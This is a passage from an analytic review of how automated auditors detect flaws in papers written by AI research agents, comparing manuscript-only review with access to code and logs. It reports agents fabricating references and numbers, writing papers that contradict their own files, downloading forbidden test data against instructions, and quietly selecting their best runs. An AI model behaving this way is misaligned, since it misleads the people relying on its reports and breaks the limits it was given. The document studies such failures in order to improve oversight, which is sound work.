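Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran into a similar problem with individual numbers. A research agent may leave thousands of result entries, and the same value can appear in several of them with different meanings. Their checker uses the words around a number in the paper to identify the entry it should have come from, and certifies the number only if the match is clear. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications, but the checker certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined. The annotators could trace more than half of the rest to a proper source, which the checker had been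 unable to do. A language model with the same evidence traced more of the sound claims, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed numbers.

They also had a different model regrade 30 of the submissions, using the benchmark's official instructions but a different software set-up. It passed twice as many as the official judge did, so two auditors who have all the artifacts can still disagree about which papers are acceptable.

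Some developers try to handle long, untidy traces by controlling how the auditor reads them. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) audited research runs that averaged nearly 800 steps. One model goes through the run in segments, answers a fixed set of questions and keeps notes on goals, constraints and results. A simple program prevents it from finishing until it has covered every segment, and a second model checks each suspicion against the evidence. On 60 runs annotated by human experts, the method reached an F1 of 0.852. That score measures agreement with experts who annotated the same runs, so it can't show how much worse the auditor would do with only the final report.

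Other studies from 2026 support the use of artifacts by describing the faults that reviewers found when they had access to them. In *FARS* (2026), a study of a fully automated research system, reviewers checked claims against code, logs and raw outputs. It concludes that text-only evaluation would miss the most serious errors, including mismatches between code and paper, untraceable numbers and nonexistent references. This is convincing for the mismatches, which nobody can see without the code, but less so for the references, which a reader with only the manuscript can look up. *ScientistOne* (2026) also compares papers with code, evaluation results and bibliographies. In one of its checks, a language model compares the method section with the code, which cannot be done from the text alone. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* includes two kinds of automated review of the same 117 papers,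 but they differ in both the reviewer and the evidence, so this is not a controlled comparison.

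## What counts as a detection: hits, false alarms and the option to abstain

Access to the logs and code raised the auditor's hit rate from 47.0% to 78.3% in tests by Luo and colleagues. The hit rate alone is a poor measure of an auditor, because an auditor can raise it by flagging more papers.

Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate corrects for how often an auditor flags papers. The difference is zero for an auditor that flags at random, however often it does so, and 100 points for a perfect one. Luo and colleagues' auditor scored about 3 points with only the manuscript and about 48 with the artifacts. Without the artifacts, it was little better than random flagging, although its hit rate alone made it look mediocre.

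F1 can also mislead because it doesn't count sound papers that the auditor correctly clears. If half the items are flawed, an auditor that flags everything without any judgement has a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.67. That is higher than the 0.48 from manuscripts and not far below the 0.75 with artifacts.

### When one paper in ten is flawed

In the experiment, half the projects had the flaw. The share of papers submitted to journals that have any one flaw is unknown and may be much lower. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 papers, 100 of which have a particular flaw, and the auditor's hit and false alarm rates are the same as in the experiment.

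| 1,000 papers, 100 of them flawed | Manuscript only | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 47 | 78 |
| Sound papers flagged | 398 | 270 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 22% |
| Flawed papers among those not flagged | 53 of 555 (10%) | 22 of 652 (3%) |

Without the artifacts, the editor would do almost as well by choosing papers at random. The artifacts double the share of flags that are correct, but nearly four out of five flags still fall on sound papers, far too many to justify rejecting a paper because it was flagged. These flags would be more useful for choosing which papers to read first. A person who checked the 348 flagged papers by hand could find up to 78 of the 100 flawed ones, while 348 papers chosen at random would contain about 35.

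A flag would be right more often than not only if more than about 28% of the papers had the flaw. Some faults may be that common. Shen and colleagues found a mismatch between document and code in 28 of 96 agent-written repositories, or 29%.

Checking for several flaws makes false alarms more common. If the auditor's errors on the four flaws were independent, about 77% of papers with none of the flaws would receive at least one flag, even if the auditor had the artifacts. The errors probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but an editor who ran all four checks would still have to clear many sound papers.

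### Guessing and abstaining

Luo and colleagues' auditor had to answer YES or NO. When a manuscript gives no indication either way, such an auditor can only guess, and on a balanced set about half of its guesses will be right. An accuracy of 51.4% would therefore be expected even from a very capable auditor if the manuscripts contained almost no relevant evidence.

With "uncertain" as a third answer, the strongest auditor that Queen and colleagues tested had an F1 of only 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's report without the trace. That looks much worse than Luo and colleagues' 0.48. The auditor's judgement wasn't necessarily worse than random, even though tossing a coin for each claim would give an F1 of 0.50.

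With 25 corrupted claims among 50, F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × hits / (25 + flags)

The auditor's F1 of 0.268 is low because it flagged few of the 50 claims, on average no more than about nine unless its judgement was worse than random. If every flag was right, that score corresponds to about four hits, a hit rate near 15%. If the auditor flagged claims at random, so that half its flags were right, it would reach the same score with about nine flags.

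A hypothetical example shows how much the answer format matters. An auditor reads a report with 50 claims, 25 of them corrupted. The auditor recognises four of the corrupted claims from the text and has no idea about the other 46 claims.

| The same auditor | Hits | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "uncertain" on the other 46 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.28 |
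| Must answer, and tosses a coin on the other 46 | about 14.5 | about 12.5 | 54% | 0.56 |

Forcing the auditor to guess doubles its F1 but makes its flags much less reliable. The auditor that can abstain scores lower but would serve an editor better, because all four of its flags are correct and its uncertain verdicts show where more evidence is needed.

A rough correction for guessing makes the two studies easier to compare. It assumes that an auditor recognises some of the flaws and flags the rest by luck, at the same rate at which it flags sound items:

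share recognised = (hit rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

By this estimate, Luo and colleagues' auditor recognised about 5% of flaws from the manuscript and 69% with the artifacts. Queen and colleagues' auditor recognised at most about 15% from DiscoveryAgent's report alone. The flaws were different and the assumption is crude, but both results suggest that the auditors could recognise very few flaws from text alone. The rules about answering largely explain the gap between the F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.268.

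Studies that allow abstention could avoid this confusion by reporting how often the auditor flags, clears and abstains, separately for flawed and sound items.

### How serious an objection has to be

An auditor also needs a rule for when an objection is serious enough to count as a flag. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how much this rule and the task's wording affect the results. The auditors in the study read code, small packages of reported results, and datasets, but the study doesn't compare audits with and without artifacts. Dong preregistered the experiments, fixing the hypotheses and the main analysis before calling any model.

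Dong used tests, reruns and deliberately inserted faults, rather than a model's judgment, to determine which items were faulty. In the first experiment, a Claude model wrote short Python functions, and Dong ran two sets of tests on them. A function counted as defective if it passed the tests the model had seen but failed the hidden ones, and as correct if it passed both. For scientific code, scientists wrote the numerical tests. Dong checked reported results by rerunning the programs, and inserted the faults in the datasets. These methods don't rely on anyone's opinion of each item, but passing a test suite doesn't prove that a program is right, and other researchers have found that some of the scientific tests reject correct solutions.

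The main auditor was GPT-5.6 Terra. An item counted as flagged if any reading of it contained an objection that the model graded as serious enough to block the work.

| What Terra audited | Defective code flagged | Correct code flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 14 points |
| Scientific code, whole problem as the task, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 19 points |
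| Scientific code, one step as the task, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 37 points |
| Scientific code, one step as the task, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 42 points |

Each scientific function carried out one step of a larger problem. The first version of the task opened with the whole problem, and Terra sometimes objected that correct code for a single step didn't solve it. After seeing this result, Dong registered a second version with the same programs. It named the step as the work to be judged, moved the larger problem to the end as background and told the auditor not to expect the earlier functions.

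The hit rate fell by 15 points, but flags on correct code fell by 33, so the second version of the audit separated good code from bad much better. Dong changed several parts of the wording at once and ran the two versions one after the other, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Going from one reading to eight raised the hit rate by 11 points and the false alarm rate by 16.

Changing the threshold for a flag can reverse the ranking of two auditors. On general code, when only blocking objections counted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged four of 110 defective functions and five of 150 correct ones, while Terra flagged 33 and 24. When Dong counted every objection, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the defective functions and 34.0% of the correct ones, against 34.5% and 19.3% for Terra. The difference between hit rate and false alarm rate rose from almost nothing to 25 percentage points for Sonnet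 and stayed near 15 for Terra. Sonnet had apparently detected many of the defects but graded them as minor. This comparison was not preregistered, and the two models ran with different sampling settings, so it is stronger evidence about the effect of the threshold than about which model is the better auditor.

### Hits for the wrong reason and false alarms that are right

A flag on a flawed item counts as a hit even if the auditor objected to something else. In one reading of the 110 defective functions, Terra objected to nine. Two models then checked those objections, and by their ratings Terra had described the actual fault in only five to seven of the nine, depending on how Dong combined the ratings. Luo and colleagues scored only their auditor's YES or NO, and they don't report how many of the 313 hits with artifacts were based on the right evidence.

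A flag on a supposedly sound item can also be justified. Dong made a small package from each of 74 scientific functions that had passed their tests. Each package contained the program, its inputs, a log, a results file and a short report, and had a clean copy and a faulty copy. Terra flagged 12 of the 74 clean copies. Eight of those flags correctly identified mistakes that Dong had made when building the packages. In seven of these cases, according to the report, the program had run on the inputs in a particular file, when it had actually received them another way. The other four flags were Terra's errors.

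An auditor can also flag a faulty copy for the wrong reason. In 49 of the faulty copies, the log, results file and report disagreed, and an automatic check that traced each number to its source caught all 49. In the other 25, Dong had written the same wrong value into all three. The automatic check caught none of these because it tests only for agreement. Terra flagged 23 of them, usually after working out the correct result from the code, but two of those flags rested on faulty calculations.

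In the dataset experiment, the automatic check flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables and Terra flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, because they often caught different faults. Terra also flagged four of the 140 clean tables, and all four flags were requests for fuller column descriptions.

For general code, Dong tested whether flags on correct functions pointed to defects that the hidden tests had missed. In a new set of readings, Terra flagged 20 of the 150 correct functions. A model extracted the specific inputs mentioned in Terra's objections, and Dong ran each function and the benchmark's own solution on them. The outputs differed for two functions and matched for nine. The other nine objections gave no usable input. This is too little evidence to show that the flags were picking up real defects or to dismiss them all as mistakes.

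When given artifacts, Luo and colleagues' auditor flagged 120 projects labeled sound, and some of these may likewise have had a real problem that the labels missed. For example, the auditor might reasonably have reported a system's switch to sampled or self-made data as leakage or bad benchmark choice. Reading the auditor's explanations would show how often this happened, but Luo and colleagues don't describe doing so, so the true false alarm rate is uncertain.

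No human rated any of the objections in Dong's studies, which an AI agent, Claude, designed, ran, analysed and wrote up under Dong's direction. This weakens the judgements about whether an objection was sound more than it weakens the hit and false alarm rates, which depend on tests and inserted faults.

### Recalculating the significance of the gains

Luo and colleagues compared the accuracy of their two arms with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both arms were equally accurate. They report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four flaws after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Recalculating from their published accuracies, with 200 projects in each arm, gives much larger p-values for three of the four flaws.

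| Flaw | Right verdicts out of 200 | Recalculated p | Multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 115 → 145 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Post-hoc selection | 107 → 140 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Metric misuse | 98 → 147 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Data leakage | 91 → 160 | about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹¹ |

All four gains are still significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the evidence for benchmark selection and post-hoc selection is far weaker than reported in the paper.

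The most likely explanation is that the team ran one test on all four flaws together. With 800 verdicts in each arm, that test gives a p-value far below 10⁻⁷, and the sentence reporting the result could be a loose description of it. The team may also have run the auditor several times on each project and counted every verdict separately. For benchmark selection, that would take more than 600 verdicts per arm at the published accuracies, and repeated verdicts on the same project aren't independent evidence. A misprint is also possible.

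Fisher's test is also not the best choice here, because it treats the two arms as separate groups of projects, but the auditor judged the same projects twice. McNemar's test accounts for this pairing by counting only the projects that the auditor judged correctly in one arm and incorrectly in the other. If the artifacts made no difference, a change from wrong to right would be as likely as the reverse.

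Dong used this test to compare the automatic check with Terra on the 25 packages with consistently wrong values. Terra caught 23 that the check missed, and the check caught none that Terra missed. If each of these 23 packages were equally likely to be caught by either method alone, the probability that the same method would catch all 23 is 2 × (1/2)²³, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

Luo and colleagues publish only the totals for each arm, which don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction. For benchmark selection, the artifacts produced 30 more right verdicts overall. If no verdict changed from right to wrong, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the two verdicts on each project were unrelated, about 62 would have changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong, and the p-value would be about 0.003. The paper links to its code and data, so readers could calculate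 the actual p-value if the release includes the verdicts for each project.

A paired test can still overstate the evidence when items are related. In another of Dong's experiments, after a missing rule was added to the description of a programming task, the auditor correctly diagnosed nine defects it had missed before and still diagnosed all those it had previously got right. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.004. But the nine defects came from five programming problems, and a test that counts each problem once gives 0.06.

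The same could apply to Luo and colleagues' audit if it used several versions of one project. In a bad case, where the 800 items came in groups of five that always received the same verdicts, the overall gain from artifacts would still be significant (p < 0.0001), but the separate gains for benchmark selection and post-hoc selection would not.

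## Planted flaws and natural flaws

Even if a significance test shows that the gap between two arms is too large to be luck, part of that gap may come from how the experimenters planted flaws in the projects.

### How planting could create the gap

The objection is easiest to state for data leakage, which Luo and colleagues had to plant because neither system had leaked test data on its own:

1. The experimenters take a sound project and edit its code and logs so that the training set includes the test set.
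2. They leave the manuscript as the AI system wrote it.
3. The manuscript of a leaky project therefore contains no sign of the leak.
4. An auditor that sees only manuscripts flags leaky and sound projects equally often, however capable it is.
5. An auditor that also sees the code and logs has the edited lines in front of it.

Suppose the manuscript-only auditor flags a share q of the papers, whether or not the project has a leak. It is then right about q of the leaky projects and 1 − q of the sound ones. With equal numbers of each:

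accuracy = ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

Any auditor would score 50% on average in the manuscript-only arm, so running it would be of little use. The gap between the two arms would measure only how well the auditor reads code and logs.

Luo and colleagues mention edits only to the code and logs, and the argument depends on whether the manuscript stayed the same. Their results give some indirect evidence. They had to plant leakage and metric misuse, but benchmark selection and post-hoc selection also occurred without planting, so the sets for those two flaws probably contain more natural examples.

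| Average accuracy | Manuscript only | With logs and code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage and metric misuse | 47.3% | 76.8% | 29.5 points |
| Benchmark selection and post-hoc selection | 55.5% | 71.3% | 15.8 points |

This is the pattern we would expect if the objection is right. For leakage and metric misuse, the manuscript-only auditor flagged 89 of 200 flawed projects and 100 of 200 sound ones. For the other two flaws, it flagged 99 flawed projects and 77 sound ones, so those manuscripts seem to have contained weak evidence of the flaws. If these two flaws are the better guide to natural flaws, the benefit of artifacts is closer to 16 points than to the overall 23. But this compares only two pairs of flaws, and the pairs differ in more than their origin.

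Editing a project after its paper is written may also distort the leakage result. A real leak tends to raise the test score, and the system writes the raised score into its paper, where a reader might find it suspicious. If the team changed only the code and logs, the paper kept its old score, and auditors who had only the paper lost that warning. If the team also raised the score in the logs, the logs no longer matched the paper, which gave auditors who had the logs a clue that a real leak wouldn't provide. Luo and colleagues don't report which score the edited logs contained.

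Metric misuse is harder to plant without changing the manuscript, because the flaw lies in what the paper reports. Someone would have to delete an unflattering measure from the paper or add one to the logs. A deletion would leave a hint, because the auditor also had the task description, which listed both measures, but the hint would be weak because Agent Laboratory often reported only one measure for no discernible reason.

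### Corrupting the report instead

Queen and colleagues instead planted errors in the report by altering its claims, and left the trace intact. An auditor with only the report had at least some chance of noticing these errors, because a changed figure can contradict another figure in the report and a strengthened conclusion can go beyond the evidence beside it. The auditor's F1 was still only 0.135 to 0.315, depending on the system, against 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's trace. A large gap can therefore appear even when the planted error is in the text.

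Queen and colleagues left the correct version of every claim in the trace, which made the task easier for the auditor with the trace. When a mistake is real, the trace may not contain the correct version. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, may have kept the manuscript-only auditor's performance at chance.

### What real flaws leave in the text

The main reply to the objection is that real leakage is often invisible in the text too. A system that has trained on its test data can still describe a proper split, and the reviewer then receives the same kind of manuscript as in the planted projects. In that case, a reviewer could do no better than chance.

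The natural flaws that Luo and colleagues found partly support this reply. In four of the seven runs in which a system had replaced the dataset with a sample or with its own data, the reported test accuracy was far above the limit set by the flipped labels. An auditor with the task description, which gave that limit as the best earlier result, could have seen that something was wrong. In the other three runs, the reported accuracy was below the limit or no more than one point above it, so an auditor could not have detected the problem from the score.

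Real leaks have also turned up in later systems. Queen and colleagues found that their own DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data during a task on predicting the effects of protein mutations, despite an instruction not to. An audit agent traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round when it happened. The team restored the state saved before that round and continued with tighter controls. They also excluded Kosmos from the same task because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels from the internet. These cases show that a trace can expose a natural leak, but nobody tested whether a reader of the final reports would have suspected one.

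There is similar anecdotal evidence from human-written papers. One scientist in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* credited an AI reviewer with finding a problem in the raw code that, if real, nobody could have detected from the manuscript.

Planting flaws also makes the labels certain and lets experimenters create as many examples as they need. With natural flaws, someone has to inspect each project and decide whether it is flawed. People can do this consistently when the question is narrow. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had two annotators independently judge whether 48 numbers in agent-written papers had a proper source. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

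Natural flaws don't entirely remove the built-in advantage of auditors who see the artifacts. Inspectors usually find these flaws by reading the artifacts, so they label a paper "sound" if its flaw leaves no sign there. An auditor with the same artifacts searches the evidence the inspectors used, while a manuscript-only auditor has to match labels based on evidence it never saw.

It would be better to plant the leak in the code before the experiments begin, then let the AI system run them and write its paper from the results. The label would still be certain, and the manuscript would contain whatever signs a leak normally leaves. This would require a full run for every flawed project, and neither Luo and colleagues nor Queen and colleagues did it.

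### A study of 117 papers with natural flaws

The largest study to review papers with natural flaws both with and without their artifacts is *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, published in May 2026 by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Cornell University. They built ResearchArena, a simple framework that gives a general-purpose coding agent short guidelines for each stage of choosing an idea, planning and running experiments, and writing a paper. The guidelines prohibited fabricating results and required the agents to copy every number exactly from their result files.

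The team tested three agents, each with its own developer's model: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields of computer science, producing 39 papers. Five of the fields, such as compiler optimisation, needed only CPUs, while the other eight, such as computer vision, needed a GPU.

The papers then went through three kinds of assessment. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated service, read only the manuscript and scored it on the 0–10 scale of the ICLR conference. The three coding agents then each reviewed all 117 papers, including their own, for a total of 351 reviews. They had read-only access to the code, logs and result files, so they could check the evidence. Finally, two of the study's authors jointly inspected each paper, its artifacts and all its reviews.

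The reviews with the workspace had lower average scores, by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. The human inspectors concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

The next table shows what they found, with counts calculated from the published percentages. "Paper contradicts artifacts" covers results and settings that differ from the files. An underpowered paper has too little evidence for its claims, for example because it relies on one small dataset or a single random seed, or is presented as a pilot study.

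| Papers with the flaw, of 39 per agent | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts artifacts | 12 (31%) | 2 (5%) | 30 (77%) |
| Fake or incorrect references | 14 (36%) | 3 (8%) | 28 (72%) |
| Underpowered experiments | 10 (26%) | 16 (41%) | 32 (82%) |
| Plan/execution mismatch | 7 (18%) | 8 (21%) | 13 (33%) |

How much each agent attempted seems to explain some of the differences. Kimi Code planned about 13 experiments per paper and spent the least time on its runs, 4.1 hours on average. Claude Code planned almost 11 and spent 13 hours. Codex planned fewer than six, which left less to go wrong but made many of its papers too narrow to prove much.

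These figures strengthen the reply to the objection, because 44 of the 117 papers contradicted their own files even though nobody had planted flaws in them. The labels are less certain than labels for planted flaws. The inspectors had read the reviews before judging the papers, so they may have picked up suspicions from the reviews. They also worked jointly, so we don't know how often they would have agreed independently.

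### Natural flaws in other agents' papers

The rates depend heavily on the agent, and newer models can do much better. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed, nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. A language-model judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. The task required records such as a training log for each seed, but 128 submissions lacked adequate ones.

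Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke down the judge's verdicts by criterion and found almost no violations for leakage, hard-coded values or outside code. Leakage, which produced the largest gain in Luo and colleagues' experiment, was therefore rare in this sample. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. The errors that Queen and colleagues planted look closer to the ones these agents make naturally, because a misattributed number also leaves a genuine record in the files that an auditor can compare with the paper.

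Careful inspection sometimes finds no serious misconduct. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers and found no significant reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results.

### Why the fall in scores doesn't measure the value of artifacts

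The two kinds of automated review in the Cornell study used different reviewers and also differed in their access to the workspace. The reviewers' severity varied far more than the scores fell.

| Average score given by | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford reviewer, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Claude Code, with workspace | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
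| Codex, with workspace | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code, with workspace | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

If Kimi Code were the only reviewer, access to the workspace would appear to raise the scores of all three agents' papers, whereas if Codex were the only reviewer, it would appear to lower the scores of Claude Code's and Kimi Code's papers by more than two points. The published drops of 0.4 to 0.9 points are averages over this particular panel of reviewers.

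The instructions also differed. The coding agents could give only even scores, had to make at least five online searches before judging novelty, and had to look up the references. The rubric called for automatic rejection if a paper had a fake reference or a number that differed from the result files. Fake references were about as common as contradictions between paper and artifacts, and a reviewer can check references without the workspace, so some of the fall in scores may come from the references alone.

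The drops in score also don't match the flaws in the papers. Kimi Code's papers contradicted their artifacts two and a half times as often as Claude Code's, but the scores of both fell by almost the same amount. At least 22 of the 117 papers scored higher with the workspace than without it.

A score is also a poor record of what the reviewer detected. One of Claude Code's papers, on the order in which a compiler applies its optimisations, claims results on 87 benchmark programs, but the artifacts support only 20. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* presents this as an example of a mismatch that is hard to see in the paper alone. Yet the paper's score fell only from 5.60 in the manuscript-only review to 5.33 when reviewers had the workspace. An average of 5.33 means that at least one reviewer with the workspace gave it 6 or more, even though the rubric called for rejection. That reviewer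 may have missed the mismatch or noticed it and thought it minor. By contrast, a privacy paper by Kimi Code got 5.30 from the manuscript-only reviewer and zero from all three agents with the workspace. The study doesn't report hit rates or false alarm rates for either kind of review.

The reviewing agents had also written the papers. The team looked for favouritism and found that each reviewer's general severity mattered much more, as the table suggests. Kimi Code gave its lowest marks to its own papers. After a simple adjustment for each reviewer's severity and each author's average score, all three agents were still slightly generous to their own papers, by about 0.6 points for Codex, 0.3 for Claude Code and 0.2 for Kimi Code. When reviewing, an agent may also miss the kind of mistake it tends to make as an author.

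### Opposite trends on CPUs and GPUs

In the study, scores fell more for GPU papers than for CPU papers for all three agents. This result is harder to explain as a difference in severity, because a reviewer that is equally strict in every field would lower both sets of scores by the same amount.

| Fall in score, manuscript only to workspace | CPU fields | GPU fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's papers | 0.74 | 0.92 |
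| Codex's papers | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Kimi Code's papers | 0.43 | 1.12 |

The manuscript-only reviewer scored Codex's GPU papers 0.61 points higher than its CPU papers and Kimi Code's 0.20 points higher, and scored Claude Code's about the same in both groups. The agents with the workspace scored the CPU papers higher for all three, by 0.26 points for Claude Code, 0.03 for Codex and 0.50 for Kimi Code.

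The team's explanation is that agents can write more polished papers in popular GPU fields, with more figures and familiar baselines, but the experiments are harder to run correctly. Reviewers who check the code then find incomplete runs and mismatched results. If so, this would be a real effect of access to artifacts.

The human inspection only partly supports it. Underpowered experiments were more common in GPU papers, at 56% against 40%, but a reader can often see from the manuscript that a study used one small dataset. Plan/execution mismatch was slightly less common on GPUs, at 22% against 27%. For Codex it was much less common, at 13% against 33%, although Codex's scores fell far more on GPUs. The most direct check would be to compare contradictions between papers and artifacts by type of processor, but the study doesn't separate them that way.

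The choice of reviewer could also produce the trend. All the GPU fields belong to machine learning, while the CPU fields lean towards systems, databases and programming languages. The Stanford reviewer, which saw only the manuscripts, uses the scoring scale of a machine-learning conference, whereas the coding agents had separate guidelines for different fields. The Stanford reviewer may have scored machine-learning papers more leniently because it was designed for them.

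### The missing arm

A clean comparison needs one more condition, in which Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code review the same 117 papers under the same rubric but without the workspace. The fall in scores would then split into two parts:

total fall = (Stanford score − agents' score without workspace) + (agents' score without workspace − agents' score with workspace)

The first bracket is the effect of changing the reviewer and the rubric, and the second is the effect of the artifacts. The published study reports only the total. The artifacts could account for none of it, nearly all of it, or even more than all of it if the agents judged manuscripts alone more leniently than the Stanford reviewer did.

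The extra arm would take another 351 reviews. Cost was probably not a serious obstacle, since the team puts the whole three-agent run at about $1,000. The rubric caps the score at 4 when a reviewer finds no source code, and a reviewer without the workspace never finds any, so both arms should leave this rule out of the overall score.

The reviewers could also list each mismatch they suspect, or answer that they can't tell. Inspectors who hadn't read the reviews could then check the lists against the files, which would give hit rates and false alarm rates for natural flaws. The team has released the papers, code, logs and reviews, so other researchers could run this comparison as long as the same versions of the agents remain available.

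## Which flaws become visible, and in which artifact

Artifacts help an auditor find a flaw to the degree that the evidence of the flaw lies outside the manuscript. One paper can have evidence of different flaws in different places. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe a paper that claims to generate 3D city scenes from written instructions. Their automated reviewer, also called FactReview, checks a paper's claims against the literature, the paper's own reasoning and the code, and runs the code where it can. It raised these problems, among others:

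- **Misplaced credit.** The paper credits one module with the largest improvement in image quality. Its own ablation shows that removing this module worsens FID, a quality measure on which lower is better, by 4.49, while removing a different module worsens it by 15.38.
- **A control that does nothing.** The paper says that the user's text controls the scene, but the code picks from a set of predefined descriptions. FactReview ran the same scene with "university campus" and then with "industrial district", and the renderer received identical descriptions.
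- **A score that doesn't come back.** The paper reports an FID of 368.72. Two new runs gave 392.46 and 390.18, and FactReview found no explanation in the settings.

A careful reader of the manuscript could notice the misplaced credit. The other two problems leave no sign there.

### Four places where the evidence can lie

| Where the evidence lies | Typical flaws | What artifacts add |
|---|---|---|
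| The manuscript | Small samples, missing baselines, conclusions that the paper's own tables contradict | Little |
| The code | Data leakage, methods that the paper describes but the code lacks | Most of the evidence |
| Logs and result files | Invented, altered or misattributed numbers | Most of the evidence |
| The full history of runs | Post-hoc selection, omitted ablations | Most of the evidence, if the history is complete |

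Reading the manuscript closely still matters. Yue and colleagues switched off parts of FactReview and repeated the audit of 300 papers. Without the check of experimental design, which works from the paper's experimental section, FactReview accepted 12.7% of the claims that annotators had marked as flawed or questionable, up from 6.8%. It also accepted slightly more of the sound claims. Removing the literature search caused the largest drop in the share of problem claims it found, 14.6 percentage points. An auditor may be able to spot a missing baseline or a false claim of novelty only by reading other papers, however complete the logs are.

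An auditor would normally look for invented numbers in the result files, but *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) reports high detection rates and few false alarms for AI-fabricated tables from the manuscript alone. The method uses a language model to look for a mismatch between a table's textual structure and its numbers, and it flags suspicious papers for a person to check. The manuscript may contain much less evidence when an agent copies a genuine number from the wrong run.

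The evidence of post-hoc selection is in the runs that the paper omits. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, has one task where the agent must read 150 experiment logs, work out which ablations are missing from a paper, and judge whether the omissions amount to cherry-picking. Another task includes a draft table that starts from a baseline accuracy of 61.2 and adds modules A, B and C in turn, reaching 66.2, 67.2 and 67.7. The draft's intended conclusion is that A contributes most.

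A reader can see that the table never tests B without A. If B alone also reached 66, the two modules would largely do the same job, and A would get the credit only because it came first. The reader can't tell from the manuscript whether anyone ran B alone or what it scored.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the study removed the selection beyond the task's scope.

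### How the gains differ by flaw

If this sorting is right, artifacts should help least where the auditor already has most of the evidence. The audit by Luo and colleagues allows a rough test. All changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Flaw | Where the main evidence lies | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | Manuscript and list of candidate datasets | +20 | −10 | +30 |
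| Data leakage | Code | +36 | −34 | +70 |
| Metric misuse | Logs and result files | +34 | −15 | +49 |
| Post-hoc selection | Full history of runs | +35 | +2 | +33 |

The detection rates fit this sorting. Detection of benchmark selection improved least with the artifacts, and the auditor already caught 67% of those cases without them. An audited paper names the datasets it used, and in both conditions the auditor had the list of datasets that the system could have chosen. Detection of the other three flaws improved by almost equal amounts.

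Leakage stands out from the other flaws only when the scoring also counts false alarms. With the code, an auditor can trace the data from the split to the final test, and so can either find leakage or confirm that the training and test sets stay separate.

It is harder to clear a project of post-hoc selection. A system that properly chooses its best run by validation score will often end up reporting the run with the best test score, since good runs tend to do well on both. One of the auditor's rules was to check whether the paper reported only the run with the best test score, which many sound projects would do. To clear them, the auditor would need to know which scores the system used to choose the run. The false alarm rate was also only 25% without artifacts, which left less room for improvement.

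Sorting flaws by the artifact in which they become visible predicts where an auditor will find more flaws, but not how many false alarms will disappear, because that also depends on whether sound work leaves a record that it was done properly.

The differences in gain between flaws are uncertain. Each combined gain has a margin of error of about ±18 points, assuming the auditor's errors in the two arms are unrelated. On that assumption, the gain for leakage is well above the gains for benchmark selection and post-hoc selection, but its lead over metric misuse could be due to chance. Planting the flaws may also have enlarged the gains for leakage and metric misuse.

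### Why benchmark selection still caused false alarms

Even with the artifacts, the auditor flagged 42% of sound projects for benchmark selection. Code and logs can show which datasets a system used, but not whether the choice was reasonable. The auditor had to judge whether the system had ignored harder datasets without justification and whether its choice suited the research question, and careful people could disagree about both.

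The wording of the original task may have made this worse. The AI system had to justify its datasets partly by how they aligned with its "algorithm's strengths", and following that instruction could easily produce text that reads like an admission of cherry-picking.

Some unbiased selections would also look suspicious by chance. The 20 datasets fell into five tiers of difficulty. If each tier held four, about 62% of random selections of four datasets would include at least one from the easiest tier. An auditor that treated one such dataset as a sign of bias would therefore flag most random selections.

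### A test on less data than the paper implies

An undisclosed subsample is harder to assign to one artifact, because the evidence for it can be in the code, the logs or both. In one of Luo and colleagues' runs, Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset it was given and reported a test accuracy of 71.0%, compared with a supposed previous best of 70%.

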